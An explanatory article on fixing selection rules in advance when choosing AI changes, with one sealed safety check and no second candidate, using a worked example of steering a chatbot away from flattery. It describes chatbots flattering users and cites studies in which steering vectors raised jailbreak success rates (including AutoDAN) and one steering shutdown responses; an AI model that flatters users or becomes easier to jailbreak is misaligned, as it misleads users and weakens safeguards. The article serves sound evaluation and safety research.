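# Selection rules fixed in advance in AI evaluation, with one final safety check and no second candidate

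## What is a selection rule fixed in advance?

A selection rule fixed in advance is a procedure for choosing one version of a change to an AI system. The team writes it down before anyone looks at the data used to decide whether the change is safe enough to adopt. When the rule is applied strictly, the team gets only one attempt. It chooses a version using data it may inspect as often as it likes, then runs one safety check on data nobody has read. If the version fails, the team keeps the existing system.

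Suppose a company wants its chatbot to make fewer factual errors. Its engineers can rewrite the model's instructions, fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples), or alter its internal state while it runs. Each method has many versions that are easy to produce. The engineers want to choose the version that reduces errors the most while keeping some harm, such as help with dangerous requests, below a limit. Test data is scarce because somebody has to write the prompts and grade the answers, and a result that helped the team pick a version is no longer an independent measure of how good that version is.

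An *intervention* is a change being considered for adoption, such as a prompt, a fine-tuned checkpoint or a component of an agent. A *candidate* is one version of the intervention with every setting filled in, and the *incumbent* is the existing system, unchanged. Combining a few settings can produce many candidates. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a search for a way to adjust a small language model's answers in scenarios about shutdown. Four classifier thresholds, four maximum strengths and ten policy variants gave 160 candidates, and the researchers froze one before the held-out evaluation.

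### Exploring and confirming

*Development data* are data the team may inspect freely while it builds, compares and chooses candidates. *Confirmation data* stay unread until the team has fixed the candidate, the test and the pass mark. The prompts in the two sets can look exactly alike, but the sets differ in who had seen which results when the team made its choice.

That status can change during a project. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026), a study of how to choose training settings for models that must work on unfamiliar kinds of data, sets out which observations could have influenced which decision. The researchers looked at every outcome on two image collections and used them to design one selection method. They then froze the method and tested it on 14 tasks from two other collections they had not touched. Afterwards they compared ten selection rules across all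 four collections and labelled this comparison exploratory, because by then they had also seen the results on the 14 tasks.

Exploratory analysis looks for patterns worth testing, and confirmatory analysis tests a claim stated before researchers saw the relevant data. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) shows why this distinction matters. It studies methods for deciding when to stop language models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. On development data, a new stopping method trailed the strongest existing one by 0.024 under one selection rule and led it by 0.053 under another, although the researchers applied each rule identically to both methods. They could therefore have reported either method as the better one. Instead, they treated the lead as a reason for a new study, fixed one comparison and a margin for it, and reserved a sealed test set for a single run.

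Even a sensible selection rule can be written too late, after the scores are known. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rewrote the software around them. The researchers tabulated the held-out scores on 31 August, but their rule for selecting a version first appears in the project's history on 3 September, and they openly call it post hoc. The rule uses only development scores and they never changed it, but when they wrote it they could already see which versions had done well. Statisticians use the term "forking paths" for the many reasonable analysis choices that researchers would have made differently had the data looked different, and "winner's curse" for the upward bias in the measured score of a candidate chosen because it scored best.

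### The procedure in five steps

1. Fix the candidate list. The team writes down every candidate it will consider, with all settings.
2. Choose one candidate on the development data, by a criterion that is already on paper. If no candidate meets the criterion, the incumbent stays and the procedure ends.
3. Freeze everything that could still move: the chosen candidate, the confirmation prompts, the method of grading, the statistical test and the pass mark.
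4. Run one safety check on the confirmation data.
5. Adopt the candidate if it passes. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

The selection rule proper is the criterion in step 2, which turns development results into one selected candidate or none. The check in step 4 is a *safety veto*: a candidate can fail it, but the team never uses it to choose or rank candidates. (Some learning algorithms have a safety test of this kind built in.)

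*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) is a short example of steps 1 to 4, though the researchers were choosing a threshold inside a learning system rather than a whole chatbot. The system proposes private exceptions to a shared rule, and a gate sets how much evidence an exception needs. The researchers had first set the gate by judgement, which lowered accuracy. Before tuning it, they committed to a list of sixteen settings and a rule for choosing among them. They would discard any setting that exceeded either of two 5% error limits, then take the strictest remaining setting whose accuracy was within a quarter of a point of the best. This fixed how much accuracy they would give up for a stricter gate before they saw the results. They then ran the sweep, wrote the winning setting into the next plan and confirmed it on fresh data.

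### Two meanings of "fallback"

People use the word "fallback" for two things that a strict rule treats in opposite ways.

A failed check can mean a return to the incumbent. The procedure depends on this fallback, since the team would otherwise have no system to run. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) uses the fallback in a proof. The researchers fix a list of policies beforehand that includes the current policy, and the procedure returns the current policy when no policy on the list qualifies. Its change relative to itself is zero, so the guarantee holds automatically in that case. However, the guarantee is only relative to the current policy. If a chatbot already gives harmful answers to 8% of dangerous requests, a team that keeps it after a veto still has a chatbot that gives harmful answers at that rate.

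"Fallback" can also mean trying the runner-up after the best candidate fails. The strict rule forbids this, and *no fallback* refers only to this prohibition. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applies the same policy to a different problem, whether a language model's explanation of an answer reuses the computation that produced the answer. The study uses a development split to build each measuring method, a selection split to freeze the remaining choices, and a test split for one analysis. A failure during development could lead to a revised method, and once did, but a failure on the test split could not, because "a sequence of estimators each abandoned on failure is a search".

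### Where the parts come from

The separation of data comes from machine learning. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the one simple trick on which the whole field depends. The practice spread in the late 1980s. *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) recounts that a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of shared datasets online in 1987, and that a prototype of the speech corpus TIMIT, funded by a US defence research programme, followed in December 1988, split into training and test data. Speech researchers had at first objected to tests twice a year, but they were soon evaluating themselves every hour. A test set used that often is effectively development data.

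The Netflix Prize, a film-rating competition that ran from 2006 to 2009 and drew 44,014 submissions, dealt with that problem by dividing its hidden data. Netflix kept about three million ratings secret, computed a public leaderboard from half of them, and chose the winner using the other half. Competitors could tune their entries to the leaderboard for three years without learning anything about the half that determined the winner.

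The public written plan comes from psychology. After a run of failed replications in the early 2010s, many psychologists began to preregister their studies, depositing their hypotheses and planned analysis with a registry before collecting the data. Medical researchers had long compared several doses of a drug in dose-finding trials, then tested the chosen dose on new patients in a confirmatory trial whose protocol already specified the main outcome and its analysis. A confirmatory trial usually tests whether the drug works, while a safety veto uses the same form of test to check for a harm.

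### An example: steering a chatbot away from flattery

Suppose a company's chatbot flatters its users, praising weak essays and agreeing with mistaken opinions. Researchers call this sycophancy. The company decides to try steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it generates text. Researchers obtain the vector by comparing the model's activations on paired examples with and without a trait. A multiplier, called the steering strength, scales the vector, and a negative multiplier steers the model away from the trait.

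The team has one steering vector and ten strengths, so it has ten candidates. The incumbent is the chatbot with no steering. The team may score every strength for flattery and harmful answers on 300 development prompts. It also has 300 separate safety prompts, all harmful requests, which it has not yet given to any candidate. The company will not accept a candidate that gives harmful answers to more than 5% of requests of this kind.

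The best evidence that a setting for flattery needs a check on dangerous requests comes from Li and Kasneci (2026), *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. They built vectors for three traits that seem unrelated to harmful requests: willingness to accept correction, power-seeking and self-awareness. They steered three open models toward each trait and sent them harmful requests, both plain and in six kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). The table gives the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer.

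| Model | Average, unsteered | Average, steered | Worst case, unsteered | Worst case, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 43.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 20.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 4.7 | 51.2 |

In a supplementary test on the smaller Qwen model, a sycophancy vector raised the average by 10.6 percentage points. The rise was 0.8 points on plain requests but 22.0 points under AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, so the company's result will depend heavily on what its 300 safety prompts contain.

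These vectors pushed toward the trait, but the company wants to push away from it. For the three main traits, the side effect mostly reversed on the Qwen models, where negative steering tended to lower the rate of unsafe answers. On Llama, negative steering at the same strength raised the rate under five of the six jailbreaks, by 12.7 points with AutoDAN.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, come closer to the company's aim. They worked against sycophancy itself, but during fine-tuning. They added the sycophancy vector while the model trained on sycophantic examples, so that its weights would absorb less of the trait, and removed the vector afterwards. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on the safety benchmark HarmBench rose from 8.2% without steering to 11.9% at the strongest setting, while unsafe compliance on another benchmark, XSTest,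 fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench ended where it had started, and unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 3.7-point rise on HarmBench is weak evidence. General knowledge scores barely moved, so a team that tracked only capability would have missed the changes in safety.

The team also cannot infer safety from its success against flattery. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) compared a related training method with ordinary fine-tuning on three Qwen3.5 models. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points, but refusal of direct harmful requests also fell, by 7.1 points. In the largest, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points and refusal rose by 1.7. When the requests came with social pressure to comply, selected versions of all three models refused more often than their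 ordinarily fine-tuned counterparts.

The side effect likely arises because steering vectors overlap with the direction in a model's activations that drives refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap in six models. In five of them, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effect on one type of jailbreak, and vectors that pointed against refusal made attacks more successful. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found more harmful answers even when developers steered only for tidy output in JSON, a standard data format. Li and Kasneci can undo much of the damage by removing the overlapping component from a vector. This lowered the average for Llama from 12.5% to 2.3%, compared with 1.5% without steering. For the company, a repaired vector would be another candidate to list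 and check.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) faced nearly the same choice in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, where they tried to reduce sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B and tested eight nonzero strengths for each vector. The strongest setting was not a safe default because it made Qwen repeat itself with some vectors. They split 300 questions into a tuning half and a test half, because choosing the strength on the test data "would inflate the results", and fixed each strength before the final test. That test measured sycophancy again, so it confirmed the benefit but could not serve as a safety veto. The tuning and test data also overlapped across repeated splits. The team used several random seeds, and in each of the three test runs, between 18 and 22 of the 150 test questions had also been used for tuning under another seed. A footnote reports the overlap and says that nobody has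 measured its effect on the results.

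## How does a choice come to depend on held-out results?

The company in the flattery example could weaken its safety check without anybody cheating. Suppose the team tests its chosen steering strength on the 300 safety prompts, and the chatbot gives harmful answers to 17 of them, or 5.7%, just over the 5% limit. Somebody reads the 17 answers and notices that three prompts are ambiguous, because a pharmacist or a locksmith might ask the same thing for an ordinary reason. The team drops those three prompts, and the rate falls to 14 in 297, or 4.7%.

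Nobody would have looked for ambiguous prompts if the chatbot had failed on only 14 prompts to begin with, even though excluding them is easy to defend. Although the team ran one check and reported one number, a candidate that narrowly fails now gets a second chance, so more unsafe candidates pass than the written limit would allow.

### One analysis out of many

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains this problem for significance tests. Psychologists usually call a finding significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, so a researcher who tests for an effect that does not exist should get a false positive only 5% of the time. This figure assumes that the researcher would have run the same test on every dataset the study could have produced. If different data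 would have led to a different test, the 5% figure no longer holds, even if the researcher runs only one test on one dataset.

"The Garden of Forking Paths" writes a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for the choices in the analysis, such as which observations to exclude and which groups to compare. A researcher who preregisters fixes φ before seeing y. A researcher who fishes for results, or "p-hacks", computes T(y; φ) for many versions of φ and reports the best result. Forking paths are an intermediate case, in which the researcher computes a single test but makes choices that depend on the data, so the test is really T(y; φ(y)).

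Gelman and Loken think most of the researchers they criticise were doing this. Those researchers heard an accusation of fishing and replied, truthfully, that they had run only one analysis. Gelman and Loken came to regret the words "fishing" and "p-hacking" because honest people hear them and conclude that they don't have the problem.

It is hard to show what someone would have done with other data. Their best evidence comes from two studies published in the same journal in 2013, both comparing women at different points in the menstrual cycle. Beall and Tracy, who studied clothing colour, treated days 6 to 14 as the fertile period and compared them with all other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both teams found significant effects. Beall and Tracy called their choice of days standard practice in the field, but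 the standard evidently permitted either choice. This doesn't prove that either team would have chosen different days with other data, but it makes it hard to believe that the theory alone dictated the analysis. A researcher who had settled everything beforehand could have registered the plan.

Gelman and Loken want researchers to keep exploring, and say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time. Where new data are easy to collect, they suggest following an exploratory experiment with a second one under a preregistered protocol. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large effect in a study of political attitudes and then repeated the study before publishing. The repeat had, by their estimate, a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but it gave a p-value of 0.59.

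In Gelman and Loken's notation, a selection rule's single safety check is T(y_conf; φ(y_dev)), where y_dev is the development data and y_conf is the confirmation data.

### What flexibility does to the error rate

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much open choices, which they call "researcher degrees of freedom", can increase false positives. They simulated experiments with no real effect, 15,000 for each kind of flexibility, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave a p-value below 0.05.

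| What the researcher leaves open | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also simulated a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests after each addition, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 observations. This researcher finds an effect 22% of the time.

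To show that a real study can go wrong in the same way, Simmons and colleagues had students listen to a song and then give their dates of birth. The students who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard a control song, with a p-value of 0.040. A full account of the experiment also includes a third song, many other questions, and a significance test after roughly every ten participants. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

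The simulations count a false positive whenever any of the analyses succeeds, so they describe a researcher who tries everything. Simmons and colleagues say this requires no bad intent, because people tend to settle ambiguous questions in favour of the result they want. Gelman and Loken's researcher follows only one path. With the same options, this researcher's false-positive rate can't exceed the rate for trying them all. It gets closer to that rate the more reliably the data lead the researcher to the favourable option.

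### The forks in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation leaves at least as many choices open as a psychology experiment does. The table shows how eight of them arise in the chatbot's safety check.

| Choice | What the team could vary | How a result could sway the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Plain requests or jailbreaks | Jailbreaks push the rate over the limit, so the team decides that they are unrealistic |
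| Decoding settings | The randomness of the answers, and how many to collect per prompt | One harmful answer in five looks like a fluke, so the team averages over five |
| Grading model | A strict or a lenient grader | The strict grader flags answers that look harmless to the team |
| Exclusions | Ambiguous prompts, garbled answers, timeouts | The team looks for faulty prompts only after a bad score |
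| Checkpoint | Any saved version of a fine-tuned model | The last version fails, so the team returns to an earlier one |
| Safety metric | The share of harmful answers, or their severity | The share rises but the severity does not |
| Threshold | 5%, or no worse than the incumbent | The candidate scores 6% and the incumbent 8% |
| When to stop | 300 prompts, or more | The rate is just over the limit, so the team orders another 100 |

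Some of these choices can change a score substantially. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) describes 44 ways to make a reported result misleading short of outright fraud. The language model Llama-65B scored about 30% lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, under one set of evaluation code than under two others because of very subtle differences in prompt formatting. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs can reach 10%. In image recognition, keeping the best of 10,000 random seeds produced a spurious gain of 1.82%.

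Leech and colleagues use "hacking" to mean choosing a shared setting after seeing the results and reporting only the favourable ones. They judge that researchers could plausibly do this by accident with prompts, but not with evaluation code or random seeds. They show by example that these practices can distort a result, but do not estimate how common they are.

### The case for preregistering experiments with AI agents

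Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that this risk is especially high in experiments where language models take the place of human participants in economic games, moral dilemmas and negotiations. Experiments on people also leave many choices open, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions a researcher can try. Standard benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave less to vary. Experiments with AI agents leave many choices open, and each new version takes seconds to run and costs pennies.

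Vaccaro demonstrates the problem using anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers to get 2,430 versions of the experiment. On her index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero to above 1.0. A researcher could have picked three models from different families and reported "consistent" human-like anchoring, or just as easily reported none. Part of that range must reflect real differences between models and between questions, so it overstates the effect of arbitrary choices alone. But a reader who sees only the chosen versions can't separate those real differences from the effect of the choices.

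Her remedy is a registration form that researchers fill in before collecting data. They give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the decoding settings, how they will treat refusals, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried during pilot tests.

Vaccaro answers six objections:

- Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because cost no longer limits the search. Reviews of published studies are also almost free to redo, and medical researchers now widely register those.
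- A researcher could search privately and then register only the version that worked. The form asks for the pilot history, and although a researcher can lie about it, a dated record makes the lie riskier.
- Preregistration may seem to favour significance tests. Researchers can equally well register an estimate, a prediction metric or a decision threshold.
- Strict plans might discourage unexpected discoveries. Researchers can still report these, as long as they label them exploratory.
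- Any single registered version is arbitrary. Researchers can register a whole set of models and prompts, together with a rule for combining the results.
- Machine learning already has a norm of publishing code, which lets anyone rerun an experiment. But published code reproduces only the final version and does not reveal the ones that the researchers abandoned.

The reply about private searching is the weakest, because it relies on people to disclose their own searches. Behavioural experiments often have no test set to hold out, as Vaccaro notes, but a safety check does. If the team has never run a candidate on the confirmation prompts, its earlier search cannot have tuned the candidate to them, whether or not the team discloses that search.

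### The winner's curse

Forking paths are easy to miss because nobody writes them down. The winner's curse affects even a team that openly lists its candidates, scores them all on the same measure and reports the score of the best.

Suppose that K candidates all have the same true score μ. The measured score of candidate k is

X_k = μ + σZ_k,

where σ is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a measured score, and Z_1, …, Z_K are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Because μ and σ are the same for every candidate, the best measured score is μ + σ · max(Z_1, …, Z_K). Its average excess over the true score is therefore

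E[max X_k] − μ = σ · m_K, where m_K = E[max(Z_1, …, Z_K)].

m_K is zero for one candidate, 0.56 for two, and 1.54 for ten. Each measurement is unbiased on its own, and the bias arises only when the team picks the largest.

If a team tests ten candidates on 300 prompts, and each candidate's true accuracy is 60%, the standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or about 2.8 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will be, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy. That is about 4.4 points, so the winner scores 64.4% on average. On new prompts, the same winner will average 60%.

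Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated almost this situation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. All their candidates had the same true score, about 59.6%, and answered the same 500 questions, which varied in difficulty. The last column of the table gives the excess they found, and the two columns before it give the values calculated from the formula.

| Candidates | m_K | Formula, 300 prompts | Formula, 500 prompts | Simulation, 500 shared prompts |
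|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from ten candidates to twenty on 300 prompts adds less than a point, while quadrupling the prompts halves the excess. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) likewise finds that selection bias is mostly a problem of small samples. The bias builds up while the candidates are close and becomes negligible once one is well ahead.

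Equal candidates are the worst case. The winner's error can never be larger than the largest error among the ten, so the formula gives an upper bound. If one candidate is far better than the rest, it will usually win with little help from luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect for decisions in general, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulated figures, but the disappointment still shrank as the true values moved further apart.

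The winner may still be a good choice. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) points out that a team can choose well with biased estimates, because choosing only requires getting the order right. But if the team treats the winning score as a measurement of how good the winner is and compares it with a safety limit, it can adopt something unsafe. Suppose ten steering strengths each have a true harmful-answer rate of 7%, and the team picks the one with the lowest rate on 300 prompts. If the errors are independent, the chosen strength's measured rate will be just under 5% on average, so it will seem to meet the company's limit.

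Cawley and Talbot showed in 2010 that any score used to choose a model is noisy because it comes from a finite sample, and that extensive tuning on a validation set can produce a model that does well there but worse on unseen data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) treats their study as the foundation of the subject. People mostly cite the 2010 study for its advice to use nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop tests the result on data the inner loop never used.

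### Why shared prompts change the figure

The formula applies when errors are independent, but a team normally gives every candidate the same prompts. If the 300 prompts happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together. This shared error does not affect which candidate wins, so only the errors that differ between candidates contribute to the winner's curse.

How much of the excess remains depends on how often the candidates disagree. Two unrelated candidates that are each right 60% of the time will differ on 48% of prompts, since one is right and the other wrong with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4. Neighbouring steering strengths might differ on only 10%. If all candidates have the same true score and every pair disagrees at the same rate, the excess is proportional to the square root of that rate. Lowering the rate from 48% to 10% multiplies the excess by √(10/48), or about 0.46, which reduces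 the 4.4 points in the example to about 2.0.

Shared prompts also make comparisons with the incumbent more precise, if the incumbent answers them too. But they don't correct the error the candidates share. If the sample contains unusually few dangerous requests, every candidate will look safer than it is, and the team cannot tell this from the differences between candidates.

### How repeated looks use up a held-out set

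A team can also choose among candidates one at a time. Suppose it tries a steering strength on the safety prompts and gets a harmful-answer rate of 6%. It lowers the strength and gets 5.5%. It then adds a line to the chatbot's instructions, gets 4.8% and stops. Because the team kept changing the chatbot until it got a rate it accepted, the 4.8% is closer to the best of three scores than to one independent measurement. This is true even though each step was sensible and the team may never have read the prompts. Reading the failures makes the score more biased, because the team can then tailor its changes to those prompts.

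Once a team has used results on held-out prompts to make a choice, those prompts have become development data. The team then needs new prompts for the safety check, unless it used an algorithm that limits how much each look at the results reveals. How the team uses the results matters more than how many times it looks at them. A result that could not have changed any decision does no damage, although it is hard to be sure of that once people have seen it.

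*Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) examines forward search, which builds a statistical model by adding one variable at a time. A single decision may introduce almost no bias, but the bias is likely to compound as the search continues. The same can happen when software runs the search. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) finds that a self-improvement loop's own estimate of its progress is too optimistic.

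Leech and colleagues call further tuning after a test "over-hyping", and note that it biases the result even if every round uses cross-validation correctly. When researchers reuse one test set across successive papers and borrow each other's settings, as happened with the image collection ImageNet, the whole field trains on the test set, even if each team uses it only once.

### Measuring the procedure instead of the winner

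Zhang and colleagues propose a correction for teams that tune prompts automatically. They distinguish the score of the prompt that happened to win from the performance a team should expect if it reran the whole tuning procedure and used the resulting prompt. Their method, SIREN, starts after tuning has ended and the shortlist is frozen. It splits a separate pool of questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight every candidate on the shortlist, giving higher weights to higher scores, and the other half to measure the candidates' weighted average score. SIREN then averages the results across the splits and calculates a confidence interval that allows for the selection step.

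They tested it with 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two automatic tuners, random search and DSPy, each ran with four budgets between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens, so each row of the table covers 44 combinations of model and budget. "Error" is the average difference from a reference score, in percentage points. "Correct" counts how often a method correctly identified whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

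| Questions and tuner | Best score, error | SIREN, error | Best score, correct | SIREN, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

These figures make the winner's curse look bigger than it was. The reference score uses SIREN's weights, which barely favour the better candidates. In the experiments, a prompt that scored ten points higher than another got only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, while the best score describes its top prompt, so much of the gap between them may be a real difference in quality. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22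 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about tuning in 165 of 176 cases.

Their simulation is better evidence, because every candidate in it is equally good and any apparent lead must be luck. They compared two systems by the score of each one's best candidate. When both had three candidates, the first system won 48.3% of the time, close to chance. When it had 50 candidates and the second still had three, it won 94.0% of the time.

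## How is one candidate chosen in stages?

The winner's curse inflates the top-scoring candidate's score, but the team still has to choose one. A staged rule splits that choice into small decisions, and the team fixes how it will make each one before it scores anything. The version below uses only development data and returns either one candidate for the final safety check or NONE, which means the incumbent stays.

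```
Fixed beforehand: screening limit, minimum gain, tie width,
                  order of preference

1. List every candidate with all its settings. Close the list.
2. For each candidate, measure its harm and its gain over the incumbent.
3. eligible = candidates whose harm is within the screening limit
4. If eligible is empty, return NONE.
5. best = the largest gain in eligible
6. If best < minimum gain, return NONE.
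7. near_best = candidates in eligible whose gain is at least
               the minimum gain and at least (best - tie width)
8. Return the candidate in near_best that comes first
   in the order of preference.
```

In the flattery example, suppose the unsteered chatbot flatters users on 40% of the development prompts. The team sets a screening limit of 4% harmful answers, a minimum reduction in flattery of 5 percentage points and a tie width of 1 point. It prefers weaker steering to stronger.

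### What each line prevents

Line 1 fixes the list of candidates so that the team can't add more after seeing results. Otherwise, a team that sees good scores at strengths 7 and 8 may try 7.5, then 7.7, and soon lose track of how many candidates it has compared.

Line 2 runs every candidate and the incumbent on the same prompts. The gains are used only to rank the candidates, because the largest one is probably an overestimate. For example, *CoEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models develop agent systems, reports a run in which the final candidate solved 42 of the 51 tasks used for selection but only 22 of the 51 test tasks. Harder test tasks could explain part of that gap.

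The screen in line 3 rejects a candidate that does unacceptable harm, however large its benefit. The team has to decide whether to apply the limit to the measured harm or to a more cautious estimate. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* tests both options, allowing a stopping method to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. The first screen looked only at the measured loss, while the second also required a 95% upper bound on the loss, estimated by resampling the questions, to stay within one point. On the sealed test set, the settings from the first screen lost more than a point in five of six combinations of method and benchmark, while the settings from the second stayed within the limit in all six. The second screen also reduced the computation saved, from 34% to 24% for the new method and from 36% to 19% for the model's own exit gate. This reversed the ranking of the two methods,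 as it had on the development data.

Lines 4 and 6 allow the rule to choose nothing. Without them, some candidate always wins, even if all of them are harmful or useless. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, allows for this by including a steering strength of zero on the list. Raj steered four language models on seven behaviours, in both directions. When the models could lose at most one percentage point on three capability benchmarks, the rule chose zero in 32 of the 56 cases. *COVER* (2026) describes a system that labels stages of sleep and may leave parts of a recording unlabelled. If no acceptance rule keeps its errors within the limit, it leaves the whole recording unlabelled. In *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction* (2026), choosing nothing also meant that the researchers would leave the later sealed data closed. They do not claim that they wrote this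 rule before seeing how the features performed in development.

The minimum gain also guards against luck. With ten useless strengths and 300 prompts, the winner's curse alone can produce an average apparent gain of up to 4.4 points. A minimum of 5 points is above that average, but luck will sometimes produce a gain above 5.

Lines 7 and 8 deal with near-ties. A one-point difference between two candidates may be noise, and a team without a written preference will choose between them after seeing everything else about them. Preferring the weaker intervention is a sensible default because it leaves more of the incumbent unchanged. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* broke ties in favour of policies with fewer unintended changes, fewer interventions and smaller average strengths.

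### Safety first, benefit first or a weighted score

The order of the steps can change which candidate is chosen. The table gives invented development results for the five strongest settings. Strengths 1 to 5 each reduced flattery by less than 5 points. The last column is the reduction in flattery minus the rate of harmful answers.

| Strength | Reduction in flattery (points) | Harmful answers (%) | Weighted score |
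|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 9 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 9 | 11 |

| Order | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Safety screen, then best benefit | Strength 7 |
| Best benefit, then safety | NONE |
| Weighted score | Strength 9 |

If the team screens for safety first, strengths 6, 7 and 8 pass. Strength 8 has the largest gain, but strength 7 is within a point of it and steers less, so the rule selects strength 7. If the team considers benefit first, it picks strength 10 and then finds that this candidate gives harmful answers 9% of the time. If the team left safety entirely to the final check, it would use its only check on a candidate that was almost certain to fail, and would keep the incumbent even though strength 7 might well have passed.

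On development data, the team could instead go down the benefit ranking, rejecting 10 and 9 before accepting 8, the same candidate the safety-first order finds before the tie-break. This is allowed because the ban on trying a runner-up applies only to confirmation data. Putting benefit first causes a problem when the team narrows the search to a single candidate based on benefit and considers harm only afterwards.

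The weighted score chooses strength 9 even though it exceeds the company's 5% limit on harmful answers. Under any weighted score, a large enough benefit can make up for a harm. The choice also depends on the weight, and strength 8 would win if each point of harm counted three times as much. A weighted score suits qualities that people are willing to trade against each other, such as speed and price, but the company has said that it will not exceed its limit on harmful answers for any reduction in flattery. It could still use a weighted score to rank the candidates that pass the screen.

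Steering researchers use both orders. *SteeringSafety* (2025) describes a benchmark that normally screens first. It discards steering directions that change the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions too much (a KL divergence above 0.1), then picks the remaining setting with the best validation performance. This screen catches broad disruption but does not measure harmful answers. Raj mixes the orders, first choosing the layer where steering has the largest effect and then looking for the best strength within the capability limit. A layer where steering worked slightly less well but did much less damage would never reach the second step.

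### Why screen for safety before the safety check?

The team measures harm twice, for different purposes. The screen uses development data to pick a candidate worth submitting to the only final check, and biased measurements can suffice for that. The final check measures the harm of the chosen candidate, so it needs data that played no part in the choice.

The screen cannot replace the check because a harmful candidate sometimes passes the screen by luck. If a steering strength produces harmful answers to 6% of requests, it has about a 9% chance of producing them on 4% or fewer of 300 prompts. If there are five such strengths and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over a third.

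Stronger steering tends to bring both more benefit and more harm, so a rule that takes the largest benefit within a limit on harm tends to choose a candidate close to that limit, where a small measurement error can hide a breach. Raj's results fit this pattern. The average effect on behaviour hardly shrank between the validation data and the held-out data, from 0.125 to 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the loss of capability often exceeded the limit. With a limit of one percentage point, 23 of the 24 nonzero choices kept a clear effect on behaviour, but only 9 also stayed within the capability limit. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 passed both tests, and with a five-point limit, 43 of 56 did.

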